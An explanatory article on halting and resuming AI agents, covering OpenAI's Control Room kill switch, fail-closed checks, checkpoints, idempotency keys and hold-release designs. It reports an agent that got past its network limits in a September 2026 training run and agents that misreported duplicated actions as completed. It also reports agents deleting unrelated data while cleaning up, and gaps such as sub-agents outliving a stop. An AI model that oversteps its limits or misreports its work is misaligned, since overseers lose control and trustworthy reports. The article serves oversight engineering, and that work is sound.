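Control Room can stop an experiment whose code is broken, because it does not rely on that code. According to Diario TI, OpenAI chose this arrangement because many researchers and teams write the code for experiments and change it often. A stop mechanism inside that code would be only as reliable as the least carefully written experiment. The engines share a few code paths, which a central team can keep uniform.

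Control Room also applies complete mediation, but between the job and the model, so it doesn't matter which tools the agent uses or whether anyone has listed them. Unlike Khan's gate, it can't hold back an action that the model has already requested. A company that handles payments would benefit from having both.

An engine that doesn't perform the check is a gap in this mechanism, much like a forgotten tool. Diario TI reports that OpenAI continuously searches for engines that someone has started without Control Room or with the connection switched off, whether by accident or on purpose. Sub-agents can also be a gap. A sub-agent that uses the job identifier of the run that created it loses access to the model when that run does, but if it starts as a separate job with its own identifier, somebody has to stop that job too.

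### What the 35 seconds include

OpenAI's kill switch can need up to 35 seconds to take effect. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the delay comes from a cache. The engines handle too many requests to check permission for each one, so they reuse a recent permission for a short time. A job that received permission just before the stop can keep using it until it expires. RFC 7662 describes the same trade-off for tokens, but OpenAI gives a specific figure for the delay. OpenAI said in its announcement that it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

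However, the 35-second figure covers all or most of the time the instruction takes to propagate, but not the time taken to detect a problem and decide to intervene. In the opening of OpenAI's post, the 35 seconds start from "a decision to intervene", while in the more exact statement that NDTV quotes, they start when Control Room receives the instruction. Diario TI points out that the post doesn't specify how long the instruction takes to arrive after a monitor or a person has spotted the problem.

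Revoking an agent's ability to act may not stop work it has already started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the program around the model may keep running after Control Room has withdrawn its authorisation, although it can't get any more output from the model. If the model's last reply started a script that copies files for two hours, the script can go on copying. Control Room also doesn't reverse what the agent did before the stop, such as changing a database or sending a message.

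All of these figures come from OpenAI. Diario TI and CIOL note that nobody has independently validated them, and CIOL reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used the system to end jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. The design is plausible and uses well-understood parts. But a maximum is a strong claim, and it is most likely to fail under heavy load or during a partial breakdown, so an outside test would be most informative under those conditions.

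A company with a similar system can measure its own delay with a simple test. An engineer starts a harmless job that asks the model for one word every second, orders a stop, and notes when the last answer arrives. Repeating this at busy times, with several models and a sub-agent, gives a fair idea of how long a stop takes to spread through the system. The test doesn't cover tools that are still running, which need a separate check.

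Control Room covers only OpenAI's research. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the company regards the systems that serve its customers as already more centralised, with existing procedures for taking a model offline. An operator whose business agent runs on an OpenAI model can't use Control Room to stop it, so she has to revoke the agent's access herself.

### The run of 20 September 2026

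Seven weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had to stop a training run in which an agent had exceeded its network limits. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times from the company's incident report:

| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent has got past its network limits | |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system raises its highest alert | 12 |
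| 10:05 | A reviewer sees the alert | 3 |
| 12:34 | Someone ends the run by hand | 149 |

CIOL also reports that the alert came at about twelve minutes, while TechSpot reports that it came within fifteen and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The difference hardly affects the total of 164 minutes.

The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by NDTV, this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Of the 164 minutes, 149 passed after a reviewer had seen the alert. Those 149 minutes include the time taken to carry out the manual stop, so they weren't all deliberation. But the manual stop would have had to be extraordinarily slow to account for much of that time, and OpenAI itself attributes the delay to the confusion. Finishing actions already under way may have added some time after 12:34.

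If staff had hesitated just as long before using Control Room, model output would have ended by 12:35, with no noticeable improvement. If the monitor had successfully sent the stop order to Control Room at 10:02, output would have ended by 10:03, two and a half hours earlier. Nearly all the benefit comes from the monitor's authority to order the stop and a reliable connection for sending the order. OpenAI hasn't shown that Control Room would have changed the outcome, and Diario TI notes that the announcement doesn't explicitly link it to the September run.

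A reviewer who opens an alert and finds the run still going may conclude either that the automatic stop failed or that the system did not trigger one because none was needed. The second explanation is reassuring, and it becomes more persuasive the longer the run continues without anyone else intervening. An alert is much more useful if it also shows whether the monitor ordered a stop and whether the run has ended, and a failed stop should trigger a separate alarm.

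According to Infobae's article, the button already existed, the delay came from deciding to press it, and no law can produce the person who sees an alert and decides. Much of this is right, but it understates the engineering failure, because a working automatic stop would have made the decision unnecessary. Organisations can also set a default for when nobody makes a decision. For example, a company might have every serious alert end the run after ten minutes unless a named person has cleared it. On 20 September, such a rule would have ended the run at about 10:12. It would also end some harmless runs, a drawback that Infobae acknowledges for any automatic brake.

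OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after the September run, although the run did little harm and OpenAI rated it far less serious than its earlier incidents. According to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian-language report by The Insider, training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

### Cutting the network and the model

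Few companies have anything like Control Room, but nearly all can disconnect a machine. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends cutting both network access and the connection to the model, which have different effects.

Cutting the network connection stops the agent from using any tool or credential to reach outside systems, including those everyone has forgotten. It is the best choice when the operator doesn't know which tools and credentials the agent has. But it also blocks replies to requests the agent has already sent, such as a payment provider's confirmation that it has just accepted a refund. Programs on the disconnected machine can keep running and changing local files, and some will retry their failed requests as soon as an engineer restores the connection.

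Cutting only the link to the model is less disruptive. The model can't start anything new, but the harness can still receive and record the provider's confirmation. Cutting the link does not stop retries, scheduled jobs or queued tool calls.

For an ordinary mistake, such as a refund of the wrong amount, it makes sense to cut off the model first, give payment calls a minute or so to return their results, and then revoke the tool credentials. If the agent appears to be attacking something or leaking data, the operator should cut off everything at once, even though she will have to reconstruct what happened afterwards.

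IR 8621, a workshop report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that disconnecting one computer may not be enough to stop an agent. The harness may run on one machine, a sub-agent on another and the scheduler at a cloud provider, while the model usually runs in somebody else's data centre. A token the agent has passed to a sub-agent works from any of these places. Isolating a laptop infected with a virus is effective because most of the virus's activity takes place on that laptop. An agent's activity can be spread more widely, so the operator needs a list of every machine and outside service that belongs to the run, and somebody has to draw it up in advance.

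### When the check itself fails

Control Room fails closed, as Khan and Tallam recommend for their own controls. If a fault or an attacker disables the service, the engines reject every request until it is back. Diario TI reported in November that this already applied to all research jobs with OpenAI's most advanced models and would extend to the remaining research jobs within days.

Refusing every request is sensible for research, because an interrupted experiment mostly loses time and money. OpenAI wrote that raising the security of its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but such losses fall largely on the people who chose the policy. In a business that customers depend on, refusing every request also affects people who had no part in the decision and may have nothing to do with the agent under suspicion.

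Two outages of OpenAI's customer services, neither involving Control Room, show how far a fault in a shared check can spread. In one, according to OpenAI's status page, a configuration change kept an internal service from retrieving essential user data, and authentication then failed across ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex. ilert's *Postmortem Library*, a collection of outage summaries, describes the other. A regional copy of a database became unavailable, and the service that verifies identities slowed down. The caches that normally reduce its load became less effective, which sent more requests to already overloaded systems until protective controls began rejecting requests.

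The second case is relevant to OpenAI's plan to reduce the 35-second delay to zero. The cache causes the delay, but it also reduces traffic to the central service. If the engines checked with the service every time, it would carry far more load and might fail more often, and each failure would stop all research. A better way might be to keep the cache and have the service notify every engine as soon as someone stops a job. Notifications can get lost, so the cached permission would still need an expiry time. Even if the delay were usually zero, that would be hard to guarantee.

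The opposite policy, failing open, lets work continue while the check is down, even if an operator needs to stop an agent. In the most dangerous cases, the outage and the emergency are likely to be connected. Someone who wants an agent to keep running has a reason to disable the check first, and an agent that overloads the company's systems may bring it down by accident. If the two were independent, a check that was down for one hour in a thousand would hardly ever be down for an emergency stop needed once a year. Failing closed has a different risk, because it gives an attacker who wants to shut down the whole business an easy way to do so by disabling the check.

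Most companies can set different policies for different actions. The shop could refuse refunds when it can't confirm that the agent is still authorised, but let the agent keep looking up delivery dates, since a wrong date does little damage. The choice is harder for services that people need urgently. If an agent assigns engineers to gas leaks, stopping it because a server is down could be more dangerous than letting it run for an hour without a working stop. Failing closed is acceptable there only if enough staff, with a telephone list, can take over at once. Otherwise, the company is better off letting the agent finish its current assignments but take on no new ones.

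Automated systems can undo a revocation. In the outage that OpenAI describes, engineers restored service by rolling back a faulty configuration. An automated deployment then put the same configuration back, because a separate bug had kept the system from blocking it, and the service failed again. Companies often have software that recreates missing keys, renews expiring tokens and restarts stopped programs, and this software treats a revoked credential as a fault to repair. An operator who revokes the refund agent's payment key should therefore also have an engineer switch off the automatic replacement, and try a harmless request with the agent's credentials the next morning to check that they still don't work.

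## Saving the state of interrupted work

After the refund agent has stopped and lost its access, the operator has to deal with the half-finished refund. She may let the run continue later, finish the refund by hand or abandon it. In each case she needs to know what the agent had done and what it was about to do. Much of that information was in the memory of a program that may no longer be running.

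### What has to survive a pause

Frameworks save a run's internal state in a checkpoint. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a guide for practitioners, describes an assistant that answers questions about company policy, such as whether a firm may dismiss someone immediately for expense fraud. The assistant drafts an answer and rates the risk. If the risk is high, the run pauses and a reviewer sees the draft, the rating and the relevant policy passages. The checkpoint stores all three and has a place for the reviewer's decision. If the developer leaves out the component that saves checkpoints, a high-risk case can pause but never finish, because the framework has no saved state to resume from.

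This is enough for a task that produces only text. A refund needs more:

- **The agent's internal state**, meaning the conversation so far, the results of its tools and its position in the workflow.
- **The effect record**, a log kept apart from the checkpoint of what the run tried to change and what came of it.
- **Pending requests**, such as unanswered approvals, calls without a reply, timers and tasks given to sub-agents.
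- **The inputs the agent relied on**, such as the order as it stood when the agent read it. Without them, the operator can't tell whether the refund was a mistake or the order changed later.
- **The versions of the model, the prompt and the tools.**

Versions matter because an agent's settings can change while it is paused. Suppose the agent must get approval for refunds above 100 dollars, and it pauses on Friday before paying the 180-dollar refund. If a developer raises the limit to 200 dollars over the weekend, LangChain's approval component would apply the new limit on Monday and pay the refund, even if the reviewer had rejected it.

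### Why a checkpoint is not enough

A checkpoint covers only the agent's side of the work. As *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit restored checkpoints, points out, restoring one brings back a program's local state but can't undo what the program did at external services. In the refund case, the times might look like this:

- 14:00:00: The harness saves a checkpoint in which the next step is to pay the refund.
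- 14:00:02: It sends the payment request.
- 14:00:03: The payment provider pays out 180 dollars.
- 14:00:04: The harness stops before it has saved another checkpoint.

If an agent is interrupted after making a payment but before saving its state, the latest checkpoint is intact but still lists the payment as the next step. If somebody continues the run from that checkpoint, the agent pays again. Saving more often shortens the gap between the payment and the next checkpoint but doesn't close it, because the two are recorded on different computers and one always changes first.

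Many payment systems detect repeated requests by their reference number, but they can miss a repeat if the agent creates a new number after the restore. In the case *ACRFence* describes, the bank finds no match and processes the request as a new transfer.

### Writing the intention first

A better method is to record each effect in three steps:

1. Before acting, the software writes its intention to the effect record: the run, the action, the amount and a unique key for this effect. It waits until the entry is safely on disk.
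2. It sends the request to the payment provider with the key attached.
3. It writes down the result, including the provider's own reference number.

The run can stop at any point in this sequence, but the operator will find one of only three states:

| Where the run stopped | Entries in the effect record | What may have happened at the provider | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the end of step 1 | No complete entry | Nothing | Not attempted |
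| After step 1 but before the end of step 3 | Intention without a result | The request never left, is still on its way, or has led to a payment | Outcome unknown |
| After step 3 | Intention and result | A payment, as the result shows | Committed |

If the request was definitely refused, for instance because the customer's account no longer exists, no money has moved and the operator can treat the refund as not attempted.

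If a program pays a refund but stops before recording it, the refund looks as if nobody had attempted it. If it records "paid" first and stops before paying, the customer may never get her money. Recording the intention first lets the operator see which effects she needs to check after an interruption. This works only if no tool skips step 1, which is again the requirement of complete mediation.

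Khan's gate can handle part of this by keeping a log. It writes each release to disk, which took about ten milliseconds on his test machine, before allowing the tool to act. A crash during writing can damage only the last entries, which no tool has yet been allowed to act on, so the gate skips a damaged final entry when it restarts. If an earlier entry is damaged, the gate won't start until someone repairs the log, since it might otherwise release a payment twice.

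But this log records which actions were permitted, not whether they were completed. If a tool crashes after the release but before the payment, the gate will refuse the next attempt as a duplicate and the refund won't happen. This is reasonable for payments because a missing refund is easier to correct than a double one. An operator who sees "refused as duplicate" therefore can't conclude that the customer received the refund.

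### When the outcome is unknown

Suppose the operator finds a recorded intention to refund 180 dollars, with a key and the time 14:00, but no result. She has to check with the payment provider before anyone retries. If the provider lists the refund, she adds the result to the record and the matter is settled. If not, the request may have been lost, or it may still be waiting in a queue.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents deal with this uncertainty. Li built a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, e-mail and support tickets, and made requests fail in different ways. The agent might see the same timeout whether the service had done the work, hadn't done it or was going to do it later. A ledger hidden from the agent recorded what had really happened. Li ran nine models through nearly 26,000 episodes in total.

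When the service had completed the action but its reply was lost, the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes. They usually checked for the effect first and found it. When the request was still in transit, they repeated the action in 56% of episodes. Typically they checked, found no effect and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect.

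Better judgement wouldn't solve this, as Li proves. A request that times out may never take effect, or it may take effect after a delay. An agent that always finishes the job in the first case must send the request again at some point. If the delay in the second case is long enough, everything the agent can observe up to that point is the same in both cases, so it sends the request again in the second case too, and the action happens twice. The same is true of a person who has only the same information.

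Waiting helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay *Δ*. If its list of completed actions also lags by up to *λ*, the operator can trust the list once *Δ* + *λ* has passed since the timeout. For example, if the provider completes or drops every request within ten minutes and its list is up to two minutes behind, a request that timed out at 14:00 will appear on the list by 14:12 or not at all. In Li's tests with a constant delay of 90 seconds, software that assumed a maximum of two minutes got 99% of episodes right. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, 16% of episodes had a duplicate even with an assumed maximum of an hour. Few services publish a maximum, so the operator should ask for one before she needs it.

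Li also found that the strongest models duplicated actions less often on a service with no way to look up past actions (13%) than on services with one (28% to 31%). When the agents had no list to check, they usually asked a person. This is encouraging, but Li's simulated person could see the true outcome of every failed request. A real operator often sees the same list as the agent and may have to call the provider to find out what happened.

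### What a unique key can settle

A service that supports idempotency keys, which are unique keys attached to requests, carries out a request with a given key at most once. If the same request arrives again, the service returns the original result. Li's billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, so it rejects a request that reuses a key with different details, such as another amount.

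Keys make it safe to retry even when the first request is still on its way, because both requests carry the same key and only one can take effect. When Li offered keys on every kind of action that needed one, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Among 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key, none caused a duplicate. The first attempt needs a key too, because networks sometimes deliver a request twice without any error to alert the agent.

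An operator who has paused a refund can safely retry it with the same key only if she wants the refund to go through. If she paused the run because the refund looked wrong and the original request got lost, retrying will pay it. In that case she has to check the provider's list, wait and check again, or ask the provider to block the request. She should also find out how long the provider stores keys, since a pause may last longer than that.

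The key must stay the same when the software repeats an action and change when the action is new. Khan describes three ways to create one. The developer can name the key after the business event, for instance "refund" plus the order number. The software can compute the key from the content of the request. Or it can use the framework's own number for the call, if that number stays the same when the agent resumes, which developers need to check for each framework.

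The first two methods work well when the software reruns the same code with the same details, but they are less dependable when a model writes the request again. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that write code to operate simulated shopping, mail and payment apps. In a pilot, they replayed 17 such runs up to a failure, then let a small model continue and supply its own identifiers for its actions. This didn't measurably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new identifier when it retried.

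Keys computed from the request's content also had mixed results. Trofimov and Novikov worked out what such keys would have done in 30 recorded cases where an agent caused harm while recovering from an error. The keys would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the cases, depending on how strictly they compared the details. But in 30 of all the confirmed cases, they would also have matched necessary actions, such as putting a product back into a shopping cart after emptying it. Li's agents handled keys much better than the small model in the pilot, but when keys were available, every remaining duplicate came from a missing or changed key.

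The shop's own software should therefore create the key from something that identifies the business decision, such as a separate number for each approved refund. The order number alone isn't enough if a customer can receive two partial refunds for one order, because the provider would treat the second as a repeat.

### Two ways to continue a run

When a run resumes in the middle of a step, the framework can either restart the step or keep the work already completed. Restarting is simpler because the framework only has to save the state between steps. If the step only looks up information, repeating it does no harm and may return newer results. To keep completed work, the framework has to save each action's result and reuse it when the run resumes, instead of repeating the action.

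Khan tested a step that causes an effect and then asks for approval. The effect happened again after approval in both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph. It happened only once in LlamaIndex Workflows, the Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK, which all keep completed work. Khan couldn't test CrewAI because it can't save the state of a team of agents that have tools.

This behaviour is a design choice described in LangGraph's documentation, so developers can plan for it. In all of Khan's 1,000 random workflows, the step containing the approval ran again, but each effect in a completed step happened exactly once. In the shop, a step that e-mails "we are processing your refund" and then asks for approval would send that e-mail twice. If the developer moves the e-mail to an earlier step of its own, it goes out once.

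Users have run into the same problem. Six of the thirteen public reports that Khan collected describe work being repeated when an agent resumes. *ACRFence* also lists reports of repeated calls in the OpenAI Agents SDK, even though that SDK passed Khan's test. His test covers one small workflow, so an engineer should repeat it on the company's own agent. This involves placing a logging tool before an approval, approving the request and counting the log entries.

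Even completed steps can repeat if the software saves its progress in the wrong order. LangGraph saves both the results of a finished task and the next checkpoint. Khan found that in "sync" mode, LangGraph hands both to a shared group of worker threads without specifying which to save first. When the program crashed at the same point on two machines while saving the checkpoint, the task ran again and repeated its effects on only one of them.

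Khan reported the fault himself, and several other developers reproduced it on different operating systems. By July 2026 there were three proposals to make LangGraph save the results before the checkpoint. Until a fix is in place, a successful recovery test on a developer's laptop is weak evidence that recovery will work on the company's server.

### What durable execution fixes

An obvious response is to use software built for recovery, such as the durable execution platform Temporal, which keeps a workflow's history on a server so that the workflow can survive a crash. Developers put any code that interacts with the outside world into units called activities. After a crash, Temporal reruns the workflow's code from the beginning, but takes the results of completed activities from the history instead of repeating them.

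Khan ran the same kinds of test on Temporal and turned off its automatic retries so that they couldn't affect the results:

| Failure | Result on Temporal |
|---|---|
| An effect from before the pause repeats on resumption | Does not occur |
| A parallel action takes effect during an approval wait | Occurs |
| An action takes effect after cancellation | Occurs if the activity sends no heartbeats; does not occur if it sends them |
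| An action takes effect after a timeout | Occurs |

In the first test, Khan let an activity cause an effect, shut down the program running the workflow, delivered the approval, and started a new program that had to rebuild everything from the history. The effect still happened only once.

The other failures resemble those in the agent frameworks and have little to do with saving state. Temporal delivers cancellations through heartbeats, the regular signals an activity sends to show it is still working. An activity that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and stopped, while the same activity without heartbeats continued.

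Khan doesn't think any of this contradicts Temporal's documentation, which explains how cancellation and timeouts work and doesn't suggest that waiting for approval on one branch pauses the others. When he added his gate to Temporal, it held the parallel action during the approval wait, blocked it after the rejection, and still let a legitimate action through. Temporal and the gate do different jobs, and an agent that handles payments could use both.

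Temporal can also leave the outcome of an action unknown. In Khan's resumption test, the result was already in the history. But if an activity pays a refund and crashes before Temporal records the result, the history doesn't show that the refund was paid. With automatic retries on, Temporal may then run the activity again, so payments need unique keys on Temporal too. Khan recommends durable execution for new systems but warns that moving an existing agent to it means rewriting the agent's control flow.

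### Waiting for a person without an open connection

Sometimes a tool needs a person's answer, for instance to confirm the amount of a refund. Under earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol, the tool's side could send a question in the middle of a call. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains that the original call stayed active until the agent's side responded. If the person took two hours to answer, both programs had to keep track of the unfinished call throughout.

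The revision of July 2026 replaces this with a pattern that the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out. For a refund, it works like this:

1. The agent's side calls the refund tool.
2. The tool's side needs a confirmation, so it returns a result marked "input_required". This contains its questions and can also include a token with whatever it needs to continue later.
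3. The call is now over, and no connection has to stay open. The agent's side can save the questions and the token in its checkpoint.
4. When the person has answered, the agent's side sends the original call again with the answers and the unchanged token.

The same approach applies when the person has to do something elsewhere, such as log in on a web page. The revised Model Context Protocol (2026) no longer has a separate message saying that she has finished. Instead, the agent's side sends the original call again to check.

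This suits long pauses well, because an unanswered question becomes data that survives a restart. But resuming now means retrying the call, according to *the protocol learned to stop and ask* in the newsletter TinyFish. The article also reports US National Security Agency guidance that the protocol doesn't directly enforce protection against repeated actions. A tool that reserves money before asking for confirmation could reserve it again on the second call.

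The safest approach is to ask any question before the tool changes anything. If that isn't possible, the tool's developer can put the first action's key in the token so that the second call doesn't repeat that action. Because the token passes through the agent's side, the tool's side should also check that nobody has altered it. An operator can test a tool by leaving a question unanswered, restarting the agent, then answering and counting how many times each action took effect.

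### Evidence and cleaning up

Deleting half-created orders, correcting the ledger and starting again after a failed run can destroy evidence. If a bookkeeper deletes a duplicate ledger entry before anyone has copied it, it may be impossible to find out whether the agent wrote the entry twice or a colleague added it by hand. But if operators leave everything untouched, customers see wrong balances and unfinished cloud servers keep running up bills.

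Khan's gate illustrates the conflict. When someone closes a run, the gate deletes its list of released and rejected effects to save memory. It still blocks any later action from that run, so closing is safe. But the operator can no longer look up what the gate released, so she should copy the list before the run is closed.

Letting the agent clean up its own partial changes is risky. Trofimov and Novikov examined recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after changing something and the agent then tried to continue. Of 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to harm. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a rate of 24.6% (range 15.6% to 34.4%). In 20 cases the agent repeated a change it had already made. In four it deleted something unrelated to its task, for example by emptying a shopping cart the user had filled. In the other six it made a wrong new change,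 such as ordering the wrong product. In all 30 cases the harm remained at the end of the run.

The rate is a poor guide to current agents, because most of the cases come from one shopping app, more than half from a single small model, and only nine of the 200 sampled runs used models from 2026. The kinds of harm are more useful. Software that looks only for repeated actions would miss a wrong deletion, and an agent that doesn't know which of its changes took effect can't clean up reliably.

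It is usually best to copy the records before cleaning up. The copy should include the effect record, the checkpoints, the version numbers and the provider's own list of payments. The effect record then includes each correction as a new effect with its own intention, key and result. The exception is when damage is still spreading. If a public link exposes customer data, for instance, someone should remove the link at once and note what was there. The copies may contain customer data and working passwords, so the company has to restrict access to them and replace those passwords.

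The agent's own summary may help the operator decide where to look, but it can't replace any of these records. The model writes the summary from the same conversation that the checkpoint contains, so if a payment's confirmation was lost, the payment will be missing from the summary or the model will have guessed at it. Li's agents had to finish each task with a report that had a place for listing uncertain actions. In 90% of the episodes in which an agent had duplicated an effect, it reported the task as completed. If the refund agent's summary reads "refund issued, customer notified", the operator still has to check that the provider's list shows exactly one payment of 180 dollars.

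## Recording why work is held and who may release it

Once the operator has checked with the payment provider, the effect record shows how far the refund got, but not whether it is allowed to go ahead. Suppose the provider has no record of the payment and it is too late for a delayed request to arrive, so the 180 dollars are still in the shop's account. A colleague who opens the run the next morning sees a checkpoint, an unpaid refund and the word "paused", but has no way of knowing why she shouldn't press "resume".

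### What belongs in a hold

In this case there are two reasons. The operator paused the run at 14:00 because the agent was about to send the refund to a different card from the one that paid for the order, which can be a sign of fraud. At 14:20 a security engineer discovered that outside contractors could read the agent's payment key in a log file, and he began to replace it. Each of them places a hold:

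| Field | Fraud hold | Credential hold |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The refund would go to a card that did not pay for the order | Contractors could read the payment key |
| Evidence | The order, both card numbers in shortened form, the agent's request | The log file and the list of people with access to it |
| Placed by | The operator, by name | The security engineer, by name |
| Time | 14:00 | 14:20 |
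| Scope | Any refund for this order, in any run | Every run that uses this key |
| Release condition | An analyst confirms that both cards belong to the customer | A test request with the new key succeeds and one with the old key fails |
| Who may release it | Any fraud analyst | The engineer or his deputy |
| On expiry | After 24 hours the case goes to the head of the fraud team, and the hold stays in force | No expiry; his manager gets a reminder after four hours |

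A reason such as "suspected fraud" explains the delay to a colleague, but she can't act on it until she also knows the release condition, i.e. what would settle the suspicion. A release condition works best if two people who check it separately would get the same answer, as with the test requests for the key.

The agent also needs to know why its work is held and who may release it. The IdeaHorizon Team's *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a platform for AI agents that work on scientific projects for days. Its builders require the error message for any rule that can block an agent to explain how the agent can proceed. They argue that a bare refusal teaches the model to go around the rule.

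The scope of a hold is easy to get wrong. The fraud hold has to cover the order, since that is what is under suspicion. If it named only the paused run, the customer could call, a colleague could start a new run for the same refund, and that run would pay it.

### Why one switch fails

A simpler design has a single switch for each run. Metere (2026) describes such a design in *enclawed*, a security framework for AI assistants. An agent session that has started but not ended is either running or paused, and one command takes it from each state to the other. The command that stops a session permanently takes a reason, but Metere lists the pause command without one.

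With a switch like this, the afternoon at the shop goes as follows:

1. At 14:00 the operator pauses the run because of the card.
2. At 14:20 the engineer pauses it because of the key. The run is already paused, so nothing changes.
3. At 15:10 an analyst confirms that both cards belong to the customer, and the operator presses "resume".
4. The run continues with the key that the engineer is replacing.

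If the old key still works, the agent's requests are hard to tell apart from those of anyone who copied the key. If the engineer has already revoked it, the payment fails and the agent may retry or look for another way to pay. Meanwhile, the engineer believes the run is paused.

A counter that required one "resume" for each "pause" would have prevented this restart, but the operator could still press "resume" twice and clear the engineer's pause without knowing that it existed. And if a network fault delivered one pause command twice, the run would stay paused until someone sent an extra "resume", and nobody would know that it was needed.

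A set of separate holds avoids both problems. Each hold has its own identifier, so a repeated command doesn't create a second copy, and a release removes only the hold that it names. If *H*(*r*) is the set of holds in force on run *r*, the rule is:

*r* may continue only if *H*(*r*) is empty.

At 15:10 the analyst releases the fraud hold. The credential hold is still in the set, so the run stays paused, and the operator's screen can show her whom to ask about that hold.

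The software has to apply this rule just before each commit point as well as when somebody presses "resume". Otherwise, a hold the engineer places one second after a restart would have no effect until the next pause. Khan's gate would be a natural place for the check. If the gate can't read the list of holds, it should act as if the list contains a hold.

When no holds remain, the run is allowed to continue, but it doesn't have to. If the last hold clears automatically at three in the morning, it may still be wiser to wait for a person before resuming, especially after an incident.

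### Holds on sub-agents

Suppose the refund agent has handed the customer's e-mail to a sub-agent. If the fraud hold covers only the main agent, the sub-agent can still tell the customer that the money is on its way. A sub-agent therefore has to inherit the holds of the agent that created it, and of every agent further up:

holds on a sub-agent = its own holds ∪ the holds on all agents above it

Permissions in Tallam's architecture can only narrow with each further delegation, unlike holds, which each further level can only add to. A sub-agent may do only what every agent above it in the chain was permitted to do, and no permission can outlast the one it came from.

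The software has to look up the current holds for the whole chain before each effect. Tallam's chain records what each agent was permitted to do when it delegated the work, even if that has changed since. That is reasonable for permissions, which expire, but a list of holds copied when the sub-agent started would omit any placed later. If the sub-agent had started at 14:10, for example, the list would lack the engineer's hold.

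It is less obvious whether a hold on a sub-agent should also stop the agent above it. In *Research-Native by Construction*, a sub-agent that needs an answer pauses, then the agent that called it pauses, and so on up to the person or program in charge. The question from the lowest level comes first, and that level stays paused if the software doesn't accept the answer. A stop command goes down to every running sub-agent.

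Pausing the main agent when its sub-agent is paused makes sense if the main agent is waiting for the sub-agent's result. But it would be wasteful if one misaddressed e-mail held up forty unrelated refunds. Either way, a sub-agent should not be able to release a hold it inherited.

### What an approval does in three designs

Release can mean that the work simply carries on, or that the software checks it again first. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, describes a program called PunkGo that limits and records what agents do on a person's own computer. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes an authorisation service that every consequential action has to pass. Tallam's architecture has six kinds of intervention, and three of them involve waiting:

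| Design | What releases the work | What happens then | What happens when time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | A person approves | The software submits the action again and repeats the permission checks | It counts as a rejection |
| Fatmi | A person approves, or other information arrives | The software evaluates the action afresh | The default is denial |
| Tallam, "pause" | A stated condition comes true | The agent resumes | The agent resumes |
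| Tallam, "escalate" | A higher authority answers | The answer determines what the agent may do | Tallam defines no time limit |
| Tallam, "defer" | A stated condition comes true | The agent resumes | The software evaluates again and often pauses or escalates |

In Zhang's design, the owner attaches hold rules to an agent's authorisation, such as requiring approval for every payment. When an action matches a rule, the program reserves part of the agent's resource budget, logs the request and suspends the action. The agent may continue with actions that no rule covers. After an approval, the program resubmits the original action from the beginning and checks again that the agent is active and has permission. If the owner withdrew the agent's access to payments during the wait, an approved payment will fail.

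But the resubmitted action carries a marker that switches off the check for hold rules, because it would otherwise trigger the same hold every time. As Zhang describes it, the marker switches off the check for all hold rules, including any that nobody has dealt with. If the fraud hold and the credential hold were both rules of this kind, one approval would clear both. The engineer could protect himself by withdrawing the agent's permission to pay, which the program does check again.

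PunkGo also records actions without carrying them out. The agent runs a command first and then submits the result, including the exit code and a fingerprint of the output. A hold at that point delays only the log entry, because the command has already run. To hold a refund before the money moves, a company would need to combine this design with a gate at the payment tool.

Fatmi's service permits, defers or denies each proposed action based only on the action, the policy and the recorded state of the system. A human approval only changes the recorded state, and the service then evaluates the action again. This works well when an action is under two holds. If the policy requires the state to contain neither a fraud hold nor a credential hold, the service still defers the refund after the analyst's release at 15:10 and permits it after the engineer's release. But someone has to write that requirement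 into the policy, and a policy that checks only for an approval would permit the refund at 15:10.

In this design, each permit applies to one exact action and may expire after a set period, after which the service must evaluate the action again. An operator can also revoke a permit before the agent uses it. Expiry and revocation matter when holds end at different times. If the engineer needs until the following afternoon to replace the key, the analyst's clearance will be a day old by the time the refund can go out, and the customer may have reported one of the cards stolen.

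A second check should be able to overturn an approval but never a rejection, a rule that LangChain's approval component can break.

All three designs are proposals without field evidence. Zhang timed the hold procedure in eight trials with simulated human answers, and the software's part took about three milliseconds. Fatmi ran tests on a single workstation. In one, 500 requests waited for the same approval and all received the same decision. Tallam built the part that evaluates policies but didn't test the whole architecture with a live agent. These results suggest that the software can be fast and consistent. It would take a trial in a working business to find out whether reviewers answer in time and release the right holds.

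### When nobody answers

A deadline may pass because the reviewer is ill, because the notification went to an old address, or because she looked at the case and decided to leave it blocked.

Resuming when time runs out treats all of these as consent. A fraudster who has learned that the shop releases refunds after 24 hours only has to file his request on a Friday evening. In Tallam's example, the agent pauses before a high-impact tool call so that the software can check its authority again. If that check hangs and the pause has a time limit, the call could go ahead unchecked. The time limit is optional, and Tallam treats a pause without one as equivalent to a denial, so a builder can avoid the problem by omitting the limit. Resuming when time runs out is reasonable if the agent is waiting for something useful but unnecessary, such as a fresher delivery estimate.

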